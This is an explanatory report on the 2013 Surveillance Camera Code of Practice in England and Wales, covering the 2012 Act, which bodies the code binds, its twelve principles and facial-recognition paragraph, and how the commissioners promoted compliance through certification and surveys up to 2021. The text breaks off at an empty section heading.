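# The Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice in England and Wales

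## How the code was created and whom it bound, 2011 to 2013

The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice is official guidance on how police forces and local authorities in England and Wales should use visible cameras in public places. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, issued it in 2013 under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The Act also created a Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who encourages compliance with the code but cannot enforce it. The Home Office revised the code in 2021, after a court case about police use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces. By December 2026 the government planned a new statutory framework and a new oversight body. Many of the later arguments stem from choices ministers made between 2011 and 2013 about which camera owners to bind and how loosely.

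### From a coalition promise to a code

The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in 2010 promised "further regulation of CCTV" (closed-circuit television). Cameras had by then spread for more than twenty years without a law written for them. Police also ran a network of automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras, which read vehicle registrations and check them against databases. The network captured between 10 and 14 million plates a day, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a Code of Practice Relating to Surveillance Cameras* (2011). The consultation ran from 1 March to 25 May 2011, while the bill was before Parliament. Ministers wrote in it that the growth of state surveillance "should not go unchecked", but also that nothing in the plan should hamper the police. They wanted better pictures and better value from existing cameras.

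The Home Office received 107 replies and published its response in December 2011 under the same title. Some respondents asked whether the code was meant to reduce surveillance or make it more effective. Some thought that there were very few recorded cases of misuse and that newspapers had created the fears. Others doubted that a code nobody could enforce would restrain surveillance. Several wanted the Information Commissioner, who already enforced data protection law, to do the job instead of a new commissioner. The Home Office kept the new post because, it said, each commissioner's work needed its own technical expertise.

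Sections 29 to 36 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* put the plan into law. Section 29 requires the Home Secretary to prepare a code of guidance about surveillance camera systems. The code may cover camera locations, technical standards or complaints procedures, but need not cover any of them. The Home Secretary must first consult police chiefs, the Information Commissioner, the Welsh Ministers and several others. One respondent in 2011 had asked why the bill named the police as consultees but no civil liberties group, and the Act still names none. According to the Act's explanatory notes, *Regulation of CCTV and other surveillance camera technology*, both Houses had to approve the order that brought the first code into force. Under section 31, later alterations take effect after 40 days unless either House votes them down.

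The Home Office consulted on a draft code from 7 February to 21 March 2013 in its *Statutory Consultation over the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice*. It based the draft on twelve guiding principles and on "surveillance by consent", an analogy with policing by consent. It estimated that the code would cost the bodies under the duty £12.9 million over ten years. The *Government response to statutory consultation over the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2013) reported 134 replies and 81 per cent support for introducing the code. That figure needs some care because nearly half the replies came from bodies that the code was about to regulate (46 from local authorities and 15 from police forces), while civil liberties groups sent three.

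The Home Secretary laid the final text before Parliament on 4 June 2013, and the Commons voted for it on 10 July. On 5 August Lord Taylor of Holbeach, a Home Office minister, signed the *Code of Practice for Surveillance Camera Systems* Order of 2013 (the 2013 Order). The code came into force on 12 August.

### Which cameras

The 2012 Act's definition of a surveillance camera system has four parts: CCTV and ANPR; any other system for recording or viewing images for surveillance; systems that store, receive, transmit, process or check those images; and anything connected with the other three. The third part brings in databases and matching software as well as cameras. In its 2013 response, the Home Office defended this breadth on the grounds that a detailed definition would let new and more intrusive equipment fall outside it. Body-worn police cameras fall within the definition, and so do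 ANPR systems that enforce speed limits. The final June text of the Home Office's *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2013) excludes only type-approved enforcement cameras that take a picture when they detect an offence and have no other surveillance capability.

The code applies to any such system operating in a public place, even if nobody watches or records the pictures. A "public place" includes any highway and any place that people may enter by right or with permission, whether or not they pay, such as a railway station or football ground.

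The Home Office code covers only overt surveillance, which it defines as any surveillance that does not need authority under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. That Act governs covert surveillance by public authorities and requires authorisation for it. If a shopping centre's private cameras watch someone secretly on behalf of the police, and the police know of it, the operation immediately falls under the Act. The code also overlaps heavily with data protection law but does not displace it. In 2013 that law was the Data Protection Act 1998, which governed how public and private organisations handled images of identifiable people. The Information Commissioner enforced it across the United Kingdom and had his own CCTV code.

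### Relevant authorities and everyone else

Only a "relevant authority" has a legal duty under the code. Section 33(5) of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* lists them. On the local government side they are:

- the councils that the Local Government Act 1972 defines as local authorities
- the Greater London Authority
- the City of London's Common Council, in its role as a local authority
- the Sub-Treasurer of the Inner Temple and the Under-Treasurer of the Middle Temple, officers of two London legal precincts that act as local authorities
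- the Council of the Isles of Scilly
- parish meetings

On the policing side they are:

- police and crime commissioners
- the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime in London
- the Common Council of the City of London, as a police authority
- any chief officer of a police force in England and Wales

The Home Secretary can add others by order, after consultation and with the approval of both Houses.

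She used that power at once to correct a mistake. Because of what the Home Office called "technical drafting issues", the Act covered the 43 territorial police forces but left out four national bodies: the British Transport Police, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the Ministry of Defence Police and the Serious Organised Crime Agency. The 2013 Order added all four. None objected, although the agency pointed out that most of its camera work was covert and so outside the code.

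The agency's entry lasted eight weeks. Parliament had already legislated to replace the agency with the National Crime Agency, and the *Crime and Courts Act 2013 (Consequential Amendments and Saving Provision) Order 2013* put the new name into the 2013 Order from 7 October, so the duty passed to the successor without a gap. A post on the commissioner's blog, *Relevant authorities if you are operating surveillance camera systems in public* (2018), names the National Crime Agency among those bound. The four additions appear in the Order and not in the Act, so section 33(5) of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* had the same entries in August 2026 as when Parliament passed it.

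The list of relevant authorities left out shops, sports grounds, schools, hospitals and transport operators. It also left out central government departments, which some respondents in 2011 had wanted included. The Home Office promised only to adopt the code voluntarily and to encourage other departments to do the same. Its 2013 response divided camera operators into three classes. A relevant authority had to comply with data protection law and the Human Rights Act 1998, and to have regard to the code. A public authority not on the list, such as a hospital, had to comply with both laws but had no duty under the code. A private operator, such as a shop, had to comply only with data protection law. Operators in the second and third classes were invited to adopt the code's principles and to announce that they had done so.

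This produced some odd results. The British Transport Police said the code would apply more consistently to the railways if train operators, who run many cameras there, had the same duty as the police. The code also affected pubs indirectly, through licensing. A council considering making CCTV a condition of a licence must have regard to the code's first principle, which requires a pressing need, and the Home Office thought a "trouble-free community pub" unlikely to present one. But if the council imposes the condition, the landlord who runs the cameras has no duty to follow the code.

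Two estimates suggest that the operators under the duty owned perhaps one or two of every hundred cameras. In July 2013 the British Security Industry Association, a trade body for private security firms, estimated that private cameras in the United Kingdom outnumbered those of police and local authorities by as many as 70 to one, as Professional Security's *BSIA on UK CCTV* reported. Security Today's *Just how many CCTV cameras are there in the UK?* gave the association's total as 4 million to 5.9 million cameras, including those in storerooms that never film the public. An earlier estimate in Security Buyer, scaled up from a count in Cheshire, was 1.7 million private cameras and 33,433 public ones, or about 51 to one, with another 115,000 on public transport counted separately. The totals differ widely, but the ratios are similar. The operators under the duty surely owned a higher share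 of the cameras that watch streets and squares, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The association wanted the code extended to its own customers. Simon Adcock, who chaired its CCTV section, complained that the code would cover only a tiny proportion of systems, which were "already the most professionally run and tightly controlled".

When a private contractor runs cameras for a council, the statutory duty to have regard to the code stays with the council. The contractor has no such duty unless it is also a relevant authority. However, when a relevant authority hires a firm or joins a partnership, any contract it agrees after the code came into effect must oblige the other party to have regard to the code. The Home Office's draft *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* used "should" for this requirement. The final text uses "must", but does not apply it to older contracts. The requirement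 is still weaker than "must" suggests, because the council itself need only have regard to the code. If the contractor ignores the term, it is for the council to enforce the contract, and a member of the public who objects has to take it up with the council.

### What "have regard" means

Section 33(1) requires a relevant authority to have regard to the code when it exercises any function to which the code relates. In practice, the duty arises whenever the authority considers putting up cameras, keeping them, or using their images. Respondents in 2011 asked what "have regard to" would mean, but the 2013 code's paragraphs on its legal effect did not define it. The Home Office came closest to a definition at the time when it said that an authority must be able to show a court that it has considered the guidance. Under the fuller 2021 revision, as reproduced in Great Dunmow Town Council's *GDTC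 Surveillance Camera Code*, authorities should take the guidance into account and, if they depart from it, must "have and give clear reasons for doing so".

The duty concerns how an authority makes decisions. A police force that reads the code but rejects one of its recommendations has still complied if it explains why. If a force never read the code, it has breached the duty even if its cameras happen to follow every principle.

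The consequences of failure come in the next three subsections:

- Under section 33(2), failing to act in accordance with the code does not of itself make anyone liable to criminal or civil proceedings. A claimant needs some other cause of action, such as a breach of the right to private life or of data protection law.
- Under section 33(3), the code is admissible in evidence in such proceedings.
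- Under section 33(4), a court or tribunal may take into account a relevant authority's failure to have regard to the code when it decides any question in the case.

Section 33(4) allows, but does not require, a court to take into account a relevant authority's failure to have regard to the code. For example, a judge deciding whether a council's camera was a proportionate intrusion may count such a failure against the council. The code is also admissible in a claim against a supermarket, but section 33(4) does not expressly provide for the judge to consider the supermarket's failure to have regard to it.

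The code can also have an effect through criminal trials. Some respondents in 2013 worried that defence lawyers would use a council's neglect of the code to mount "technical" challenges to footage. The commissioner's office later used the same risk to argue for compliance. Its 2018 blog post *Disclosure the importance of complying with the surveillance camera code of practice* warned authorities that images from systems run without regard to the code would be "vulnerable to challenge" in prosecutions. That gives police a practical reason to follow the code, though only in cases that reach court and depend on the images.

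### A commissioner without powers

Section 34 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* gives the commissioner three functions: encouraging compliance with the code, reviewing how it operates, and advising on it, including on changes and breaches. The Home Secretary appoints the commissioner and may provide staff and offices. The commissioner reports every year to the Home Secretary, who must lay the report before Parliament. Andrew Rennison became the first commissioner in September 2012, before the code existed.

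The Home Office's *Circular 011/2013* (2013), which announced the code to police and councils, stated that the Act provides no powers of inspection, investigation or enforcement. The commissioner cannot enter a control room, demand documents, order the removal of a camera or fine its owner. His three functions also do not include ruling on complaints. The code directs people to a contact point that the operator publishes, and possible breaches of data protection law go to the Information Commissioner. The circular noted that the commissioner could criticise an authority in public. Otherwise he was to "empower the public to challenge system operators", an approach that assumes people have the time and knowledge to do so.

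Critics said on the first day that the code did too little. Nick Pickles, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, called it "a step in the right direction" but objected that it carried no penalties and covered a "small fraction" of cameras (Vincent, 2013, *Home Office introduces CCTV code to ensure 'surveillance by consent'*, *The Independent*). He wanted a regulator with "real powers to enforce the rules" and a code for every camera, whoever ran it. He cited cameras in school toilets and disputes between neighbours, neither of which the code would cover.

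The Home Office had already answered most of this in its consultation papers. It conceded that a system relying on most operators to adopt the code voluntarily could appear weak. But it argued that regulation should be "an incremental process which is largely self-regulatory", beginning with the state because public concern was greatest there, and that police and councils would set a standard for others to copy. It said that inspectors and fines would burden businesses and public finances before voluntary compliance had been given a chance, and that operators who refused to adopt the code might damage their reputations. The Information Commissioner already had enforcement powers, and the Home Office thought a second enforcer would confuse people about where to report a breach.

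The last argument is the weakest, and the Home Office's account of the code undercuts it. In the same response, the Home Office said the code went beyond the Information Commissioner's remit by promoting more transparency than the law required and by encouraging operators to seek certification against technical standards. An enforcer was therefore available only where the code repeated existing law. In *New CCTV Code of Practice*, a 2013 analysis on the legal blog Panopticon, Robin Hopkins guessed that the code might have practical effect mainly in complaints to the Information Commissioner and in the courts.

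The case for going step by step was better, but it depended on the government taking a second step. The 2011 consultation had raised the possibility of a longer list of relevant authorities, or of mandatory rules, if the code proved ineffective. In 2013 the Home Office set a date for part of this, saying that in 2015 it would review the list and how the code was working, with the commissioner's advice.

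## What the twelve principles of the 2013 code required

The 2013 code set out twelve guiding principles for councils and police forces to consider, all based on an idea the Home Office called surveillance by consent.

### Surveillance by consent

Paragraph 1.5 of the code applies the phrase "surveillance by consent" to any overt surveillance of a public place that pursues a legitimate aim and meets a pressing need. The community's consent must be "informed consent and not assumed by a system operator". A system operator is whoever decides to deploy the cameras, defines their purpose or controls the use of the images. The Home Office took the idea from policing by consent, the view that the British police depend on general public support, which they earn by being open about their powers, using them with integrity and answering for what they do.

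The code contains no procedure, such as a ballot or a minimum level of support, for a community to give or refuse this consent. Instead, operators are to put up signs, publish information, handle complaints and consult the people affected while there is still "a realistic prospect of influencing developments". But the operator runs the consultation and decides how much weight to give the responses. If most residents of a street objected to a camera, the council could record its reasons and install it anyway. The residents could vote against their councillors at the next election, but a visitor could only avoid the camera by taking another route.

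Several people made this objection during the 2013 consultation. They pointed out that consent in law has to be specific, freely given and informed, and they could not see how a whole society could give it. They also doubted the comparison with policing, which does not normally involve systematically collecting information about people who are not under suspicion. The Home Office replied that by consent it meant a general consensus of public support, based on proportionate use, clear accountability and openness about the aim. *The manufacture of 'surveillance by consent'*, an article on the draft code by the campaign group Privacy International, went further and argued that consent requires an actual choice, which the public did not have because every mainstream party supported the cameras.

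The Home Office concedes most of the objection in its reply. Operators can reasonably seek public support, but it is weaker than consent, and under paragraph 1.5 an operator can claim that support largely on its own judgement about aim and need.

### Setting up a system: principles 1 to 4

The principles derive from fourteen "golden rules" from a review of police number plate recognition led by the Independent Police Complaints Commission. The Home Office's *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* consultation paper explained that some of those rules did not suit cameras in general. The first five principles use "must" and the other seven mostly use "should". Principle 1 still used "should" in the Home Office's impact assessment, *Introduction of a Surveillance Camera Code of Practice*, dated 7 May 2013, a month before the final text.

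Under Principle 1, an operator must have a specified purpose that pursues a legitimate aim, such as public safety or preventing crime, and must show a pressing need for the cameras. It has to write the purpose down and turn it into objectives it can later use to judge the system. Available funding or a new technology is not a good enough reason to choose a particular design. The operator should consult before deciding whether to add a purpose.

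The same principle governs licensing, as with the trouble-free pub. A council that wants to require cameras in every licensed pub needs an "appropriately strong justification". The Home Office thought that violent and sexual offences in taxis might justify requiring cameras in all of them. Councils should use cameras for parking enforcement sparingly, and only where other means are impractical.

Some respondents wanted to delete the word "pressing", arguing that cameras help to find missing people and discourage antisocial behaviour even where there was no serious problem before. The Home Office kept the word because it expected public authorities to show a pressing need whenever they interfere with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

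Principle 2 requires the operator to consider how the system affects people and their privacy, and to review regularly whether it remains justified. The code recommends a privacy impact assessment, a documented study of the privacy risks, when an operator plans or reviews a system. No law required one in 2013. An operator may use cameras in toilets or changing rooms only to address a particularly serious problem that less intrusive means cannot, and must review their use at least once a year.

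The code also sets a strong presumption against recording conversations. Privacy International considered the draft weaker on sound than an early code from the Local Government Information Unit, which had banned all sound recording in public spaces. The final version allows other audio recording if the operator can justify it.

Under **Principle 3 (transparency)**, people should normally know that they are on camera, who runs the camera and why. The operator must publish a contact point and should regularly publish information about the system's purpose, operation and effect. It may withhold exact camera locations if disclosure would harm law enforcement or national security. Anyone unhappy with the response to a complaint should get an internal review by someone who did not handle it originally. At least once a year, the operator should publish the number, subject and outcome of the complaints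 it received.

**Principle 4**, on accountability, required somebody to be clearly responsible for the system and its images. The code recommended designating an individual. Partners who shared a system were expected to agree in writing who would do what and how they would settle disagreements.

### Running a system: principles 5 to 12

Under **Principle 5 (rules and training)**, the operator must have written policies and procedures before it switches the cameras on, and staff must know them. Control-room staff supplied under a contract for services need a licence from the Security Industry Authority, and working without one is a crime. If the law doesn't require a licence, the operator should still make sure its staff have the skills they need.

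Under Principle 6, an operator should keep images only as long as its purpose requires, and should fix the retention period in advance. The code sets no maximum or minimum, but operators should not base the period on "infrequent exceptional cases". They may keep particular images longer if, for example, the police need time to view them for an investigation.

**Principle 7** required clear rules on who could see recordings and why. An operator could refuse a request unless a court order or a legal right of access required it to release the images. When it released images, it was expected to consider obscuring other people's faces and to keep a record of the release. Whoever received a copy, such as the police, became responsible for it.

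Under **Principle 8**, the operator should consider approved technical, operational and competency standards and work to meet those relevant to its system. The commissioner keeps a list of these standards. An outside body can certify that a system meets a standard, but the code does not require certification.

**Principle 9, security.** The operator should protect images against unauthorised access and use, through physical security as well as technical and organisational measures.

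Under **Principle 10**, on review and audit, the operator should check at least once a year whether the system is still necessary, proportionate and effective. The review should cover where the cameras are and whether to move or remove any. The operator should also consider comparing the system with less intrusive alternatives, and should publish a summary of the review.

Under Principle 11, on effective use, a system whose purpose includes fighting crime should produce images that can serve as evidence. To do so, it should reliably record the time, date and place, and use a file format that the police can replay. Staff should be able to export a recording without interrupting the system.

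**Principle 12** covers systems that compare the images they capture with a reference database, such as a list of stolen cars' registrations. The operator should keep the database accurate and up to date, have a clear policy on what goes into it, and remove entries that no longer serve their purpose. Adding a person to a database to watch for them can amount to covert surveillance.

### The paragraph on facial recognition

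Paragraph 3.2.3, under principle 2, covers facial recognition and other biometric systems. An operator must be able to justify the use clearly, show that it is proportionate to the stated purpose, and have the system "suitably validated". A human must also intervene before any decision that adversely affects an individual. A footnote directs operators to the commissioner for advice on validation.

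For live facial recognition, the last requirement means that a computer match alone should not lead to an arrest. But the paragraph does not specify what the person reviewing the match has to check, whether stopping someone to ask their name counts as an adverse decision, or what error rate is acceptable.

The larger gaps concern who may be on the watchlist of faces the software searches for, and where police may use the software. The 2013 code does not settle whether a watchlist may include witnesses or people wanted for minor offences, or whether police may scan a crowd at a demonstration. Principle 12 calls for a policy on including "a known individual's details", but the operator writes that policy. Even a watchlist of accurate photographs can include people the police have no good reason to seek. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found no clear guidance on where South Wales Police could use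 the technology, according to *Andrew Sharland QC and Stephen Kosmin appear in successful appeal*, a note from 11KBW, the chambers of the commissioner's barristers.

### An illustration: one council's cameras

Suppose a council wants nine cameras in its town centre, including one that reads number plates at the entrance to a car park. Assaults have increased outside the late-night bars, and thieves have been breaking into parked cars. The council writes down both problems and sets an objective for each. It then considers other solutions, a step that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Self assessment tool (accessible)* still lists under principle 1. Better lighting will be enough for one side street, so the council drops the camera planned there and proceeds with eight.

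The privacy impact assessment identifies two problems. One camera would show the inside of flats above a shop, so the council masks that part of the picture. The plate reader would record the plate of every driver who parks, including patients of a nearby clinic, so the council decides to delete unmatched plates within a day. It publishes the assessment and consults residents and traders before signing a contract.

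The police supply the list of wanted vehicles and, under a written agreement, are responsible for its accuracy, while the council is responsible for the cameras. The council keeps ordinary footage for 21 days because its records show that victims nearly always report crimes within two weeks. It considers certification under principle 8 but cannot afford it that year, and it records the reason, which is enough to meet its duty to have regard to the code.

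Six months later, the parking department asks to use the plate reader to fine drivers who overstay. This is a new purpose, so the council must consult before deciding. It must also consider whether wardens could do the job.

The council then carries out its yearly review, which the Home Office expected to take 10 to 50 hours of staff time, plus one to five hours for a senior official. It finds that one camera covers the door of a nightclub that closed in the spring, and that the police have not requested its footage since. Respondents had warned in 2013 that low crime near a camera does not prove the camera is unnecessary, because it may be keeping crime low. In this case, the nightclub's closure is a better explanation. The council can remove the camera, which the Home Office estimated would cost £2,000 to £5,000, or move it after consulting people at the new site. It removes the camera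 and reports the removal in the published summary.

### What the principles added to existing law

In its impact assessment, the Home Office checked each principle to see whether it would create new work. The table gives its best estimates of the total yearly cost to all relevant authorities.

| Principle | Relation to existing law or practice | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Existing data protection and human rights law | None |
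| 2. Privacy | Adds wider use of regular reviews | £180,000 |
| 3. Transparency | Goes beyond data protection and freedom of information law | £82,000 |
| 4. Accountability | Mostly existing practice | Minimal |
| 5. Rules and training | Mostly existing practice | No estimate |
| 6. Retention | Existing data protection law | None |
| 7. Access | Existing data protection law | None |
| 8. Standards | Adds checks against approved standards | £850,000 |
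| 9. Security | Existing data protection law | None |
| 10. Review and audit | Adds published reports | £310,000 |
| 11. Effective use | Existing practice | None |
| 12. Reference databases | Largely existing data protection law | £126,000 |

The zeros should be read with caution. Where a principle repeated the law, the Home Office simply assumed that every authority already obeyed it. For principle 11, it relied on anecdotal evidence from camera operators. The pressing need test in principle 1 is also new for a shop that adopts the code voluntarily, because the Human Rights Act does not bind the shop.

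Privacy International complained that the draft did little more than repeat existing regulations. This criticism is roughly true of principles 6, 7 and 9, but it undervalues the published reviews and complaint figures, which give residents something to challenge. Checking systems against technical standards, however, accounts for more than half of the estimated yearly cost and, on the Home Office's figures, would cost over four times as much as the reviews under principle 2.

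### Better cameras or fewer cameras

Lord Taylor, the minister responsible, told the House of Lords (2013) that the "whole focus" of the code would be "on improving the effectiveness of surveillance". He said that many cameras had been put up to reassure the public and produced pictures of little use as evidence. Later in the debate he described privacy as the "countervailing balance".

Principle 11 applies only once an operator has shown a legitimate aim and a pressing need, so on paper it does not conflict with principles 1 and 2. It can also support them, since a camera that produces useless pictures intrudes on people for no benefit. But the choice of equipment can create a conflict, because sharper images make better evidence and also identify more passers-by who have done nothing wrong. Under principle 1 itself, an operator designing a system should consider what the police will need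 from the pictures. The code offers no rule for deciding when better evidence no longer justifies the extra intrusion.

Councils had to show that cameras were necessary without enough evidence of how well they worked. The Home Office said it could not put a value on the code's benefits, partly because of "a lack of evidence on the effectiveness of surveillance cameras".

### Rules without numbers

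Apart from the yearly reviews and complaint figures, the principles contain almost no numbers. They do not specify what crime rate would establish a pressing need or how many days an operator may keep a recording. A parliamentary scrutiny committee complained that the code did not define terms such as "proportionate" and "appropriate", as Baroness Smith reminded the House of Lords. Lord Taylor answered that operators should judge proportionality for themselves and then test their judgement with the public and their partners.

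The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* consultation paper argued against detailed rules because they would not fit every case, might stifle innovation and would go out of date. The same code had to serve a parish council with one camera and a police force with a network of plate readers. A fixed maximum retention period might also have become the norm, even for operators who needed a shorter one.

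The code's lack of detail makes it harder to show that an operator has got it wrong. Two councils with the same crime figures could follow the code and still reach opposite conclusions about a camera. A resident who thinks 60 days is too long to keep footage can ask for the reasons but cannot point to a limit. This seems acceptable for retention, because data protection law already applied and the Information Commissioner could enforce it. It is much harder to defend for facial recognition, because the missing details included whom the police could look for and where.

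The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* consultation paper also proposed ten criteria for judging the code's success, including better images, more transparency and "widespread voluntary adoption". None had a numerical target, because there was hardly any national data to measure progress against.

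## How the commissioners promoted the code, 2013 to 2021

Three people held the post of commissioner up to 2021, and none of them could enforce the code. The first, Andrew Rennison, was a former police officer who had been interim CCTV regulator since 2009. He spent half his week as commissioner and half as Forensic Science Regulator, according to Security Buyer. He began simplifying the technical standards for CCTV but left in early 2014, months after the code took effect. Tony Porter held the post from 10 March 2014 to December 2020, so most of the methods below are his. Fraser Sampson followed him in March 2021.

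### Persuasion without sanctions

Porter worked part-time with three staff and a budget of £300,000 a year. At times vacancies left him short of a quarter to a half of his staff, according to the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2020). In his *Review of the impact and operation of the Surveillance Camera Code* (2016), he said he relied on "soft levers". His staff looked for doubtful camera schemes through the news, social media and industry contacts, and he offered the operators advice or a voluntary inspection. Some councils stopped at once when he told them that a proposed system would not comply with the code. He had no inspectors of his own, but he enlisted the inspectorates for the police and for covert surveillance to include the code in their inspections.

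Porter asked every police force and council to name a senior responsible officer for the code. Managers of town-centre control rooms often knew the rules well, but departments such as housing and waste ran their own cameras without using that knowledge. About 95 per cent of councils named someone, which gave Porter a person to write to but did not show that their cameras followed the code.

Porter's 2018 warning about footage in criminal trials relied on the rules of disclosure. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might reasonably weaken the prosecution's case or help the accused. In his blog post, Porter argued that if a case uses images from an authority that has not had regard to the code, the prosecutor should be told and should decide whether the defence must be told too. The Crown Prosecution Service agreed, reminded its prosecutors and planned to update its disclosure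 manual.

The argument is sound but limited. Disclosing a failure does not make footage inadmissible, and a court would probably still convict someone on a clear recording of an assault even if the council had never published a yearly review. The police also have to know about a failure before they can disclose it.

### Self-assessment, standards and certification

Porter introduced his main instrument, the self-assessment tool, in November 2014. An operator uses it to check a system against each of the code's twelve principles and to write an action plan for any shortfalls. Porter encouraged authorities to publish the completed form, but he could not require anyone to use the tool, and nobody checked the answers.

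To support principle 8, he also published a list of recommended British Standards for camera systems and the people who run them. Few councils used them. Two certification bodies told Porter that only 2 per cent of councils met BS 7958, the standard for managing and operating CCTV, and many control-room managers said that meeting it cost too much. The British Standards Institution revised BS 7958 to reflect the twelve principles, but Porter doubted that the revision alone would help.

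He therefore launched a cheaper scheme, third-party certification, on 10 November 2015. Auditors assessed a system against the code's twelve principles for about 70 per cent less than yearly accreditation to BS 7958. They came from the National Security Inspectorate and the Security Systems and Alarms Inspection Board (SSAIB), and later also from IQ Verify. The national accreditation service, UKAS, accredited these certification bodies. Security Buyer's *Surveillance Camera Commissioner* described at the launch how an operator still working towards full compliance could begin with "desktop" certification and then move on to the full certificate. Successful applicants could display the commissioner's mark.

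About 40 organisations, including Marks & Spencer, had the mark by late 2016, according to Professional Security's *Camera commissioner reports*. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Raising standards through my certification scheme* (2018) put the number at 60. The 2018/19 report put it at 85, and Porter's office expected all of the 400 or more councils and all 43 territorial police forces to be moving towards certification within 18 months. That did not happen, and by March 2021 about 100 organisations were certified, 60 of them councils, according to the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report January 2020* (2021). Sampson worried that shops, universities and car park firms were outdoing the public bodies that had a legal duty.

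Certification is the best evidence of compliance from these years because an outsider examined the system. But it covers only the systems an operator puts forward. Avon and Somerset Police, for example, is on the commissioner's 2024 list for its officers' body-worn cameras. Organisations also volunteered for certification, so their results are weak evidence of how well others complied.

### The national strategy and the volunteers

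In March 2017 Porter launched a National Surveillance Camera Strategy to coordinate this work. It had ten strands at first and eleven by 2019, covering subjects such as policing, training and human rights. An unpaid expert led each strand and set its objectives. This gave Porter expertise he could not afford to hire, but some of the experts had a stake in the outcome. For example, the chief executive of SSAIB, whose auditors certified camera operators, led the strand that designed new certification schemes.

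One strand produced a template for agreements between police forces and councils. Councils paid for most town-centre cameras while the police used the footage, often without telling the council whether it had helped. Without this feedback, a council will struggle to show in its yearly review that a camera is still worth having.

For Surveillance Camera Day, on 20 June 2019, Porter's office asked organisations to open their control rooms to the public. Twelve did so and received around 250 visitors. Others refused because they considered visits a security risk. Operators could also download a template for publishing basic facts about their cameras. The office counted 379 downloads but did not know whether anyone had used the template.

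On the same day, Porter launched Secure by Default, a scheme to make cameras harder to hack. His experts drew up minimum requirements in consultation with the manufacturers Axis, Bosch, Hanwha, Hikvision and Milestone. One required installers to change the default password. Manufacturers certified their own products on a form, which the commissioner's office assessed before granting the mark.

Porter found it hard to persuade organisations to adopt the code when they had no legal duty to have regard to it, and he admitted that he sometimes wondered why they would. By early 2016 his office had approached 600 health service organisations, but only two of them had completed the self-assessment. An approach to 1,000 businesses in Manchester also disappointed him, and the banks showed interest but did not sign up. Transport for London did adopt the code, and Aston and Salford universities obtained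 certificates.

He made most progress with car parks, where trade bodies put pressure on their members to adopt the code. The British Parking Association made compliance a condition of its approved operator scheme, and 26 of its members completed the self-assessment and signed up. A second trade body, the International Parking Community, pressed its members to do the same, and 34 did. Ministers could have put similar pressure on government departments. The policing minister wrote to Cabinet colleagues asking them to comply, but in 2021 Sampson was still asking for departments to adopt the code.

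### What the surveys measured

In June 2019 Porter wrote to the chief officers of the 43 territorial forces and of three national ones: the Ministry of Defence Police, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary and the British Transport Police. He did not include the National Crime Agency, although it has the same duty. He asked each force to list its camera systems and state whether they complied with the code, and all 46 replied.

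| System | Forces using it | Reported compliant | Compliant systems backed by a self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV inside police buildings | 43 | 30 (70%) | 21 (70%) |
| External CCTV | 38 | 28 (74%) | 20 (71%) |
| Fixed ANPR | 45 | 41 (91%) | 36 (88%) |
| Dashboard ANPR | 39 | 33 (85%) | Not given |
| Other ANPR | 14 | 14 (100%) | Not given |
| Body-worn cameras | 45 | 42 (93%) | 36 (86%) |
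| Drones | 35 | 32 (91%) | 23 (72%) |
| Other systems | 22 (39 systems) | 20 systems (51%) | 12 systems (60%) |

The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in Porter's report and differ slightly from the published summary. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Response to the Government's Statutory Consultation on the Surveillance Camera Code*, Sampson gave 56 to 100 per cent for compliance and 60 to 86 per cent for self-assessment. The 56 per cent repeats an error in Porter's report, since 20 of the 39 "other systems" is 51 per cent. The self-assessment range is easy to misread because it leaves out systems that forces reported as non-compliant. Only 12 of the 39 "other systems" had a self-assessment supporting a claim of compliance. The 39 included the live facial recognition systems of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, but Porter did not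 publish which of the 39 complied.

Reported compliance had risen since a similar survey in 2017, from 67 to 93 per cent for body-worn cameras and from 56 to 91 per cent for drones. Over the same two years, the share of forces using a self-assessment to demonstrate compliance fell or stayed the same wherever the commissioner's office had figures. The comparison is rough because the office had changed some of its questions, but it suggests that forces had become more willing to report compliance and no more willing to demonstrate it.

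In 2019 each force decided for itself which of its systems the code covered and whether they complied. An auditor would have chosen which systems to examine, read the records, visited the control room and applied one definition of compliance to every force. Porter found that some forces listed a type of system that others thought outside the code, and one force reported no relevant systems. Only 16 forces reported partnerships with private camera operators, a figure he thought was probably too low. Self-assessment could also make a careful force look worse. The three forces that said their body-worn cameras did not comply had all discovered the shortfalls by completing the self-assessment tool.

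Porter first surveyed councils in February 2020. About half replied, 184 in total. One reported having no cameras, and the other 183 reported more than 80,000 in about 6,000 systems. Peter Webster, director of the CCTV User Group, doubled the figure to estimate that councils in England and Wales had 160,000 cameras, which assumes that the councils that did not reply had as many as those that did.

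Most councils had completed a self-assessment for their main town-centre scheme, but completion for other kinds of system ranged from 26 to 58 per cent, as Porter reported in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Survey of Local Authorities Compliance with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* (2020). Those other systems held most of the cameras. Town centres had 14,702 cameras across 370 systems, while housing alone had 16,901. In 2018 Porter had written that 93 per cent of councils reported compliance for their CCTV, but the later results make that figure much less reassuring.

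Nobody verified the councils' answers, and councils with good records may have been more likely to reply. After the next survey, Sampson wrote in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Initial analysis of the 2022 Local Authority survey* that councils seemed to lack "the most basic information" about their camera equipment, which is another reason for caution. Porter's results could also understate compliance, because he did not ask whether councils without a self-assessment had shown compliance in some other way. Almost a quarter of those who explained why they had no certificate did not know the scheme existed, although it had been promoted for about five years.

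### Porter's review and the government's answer

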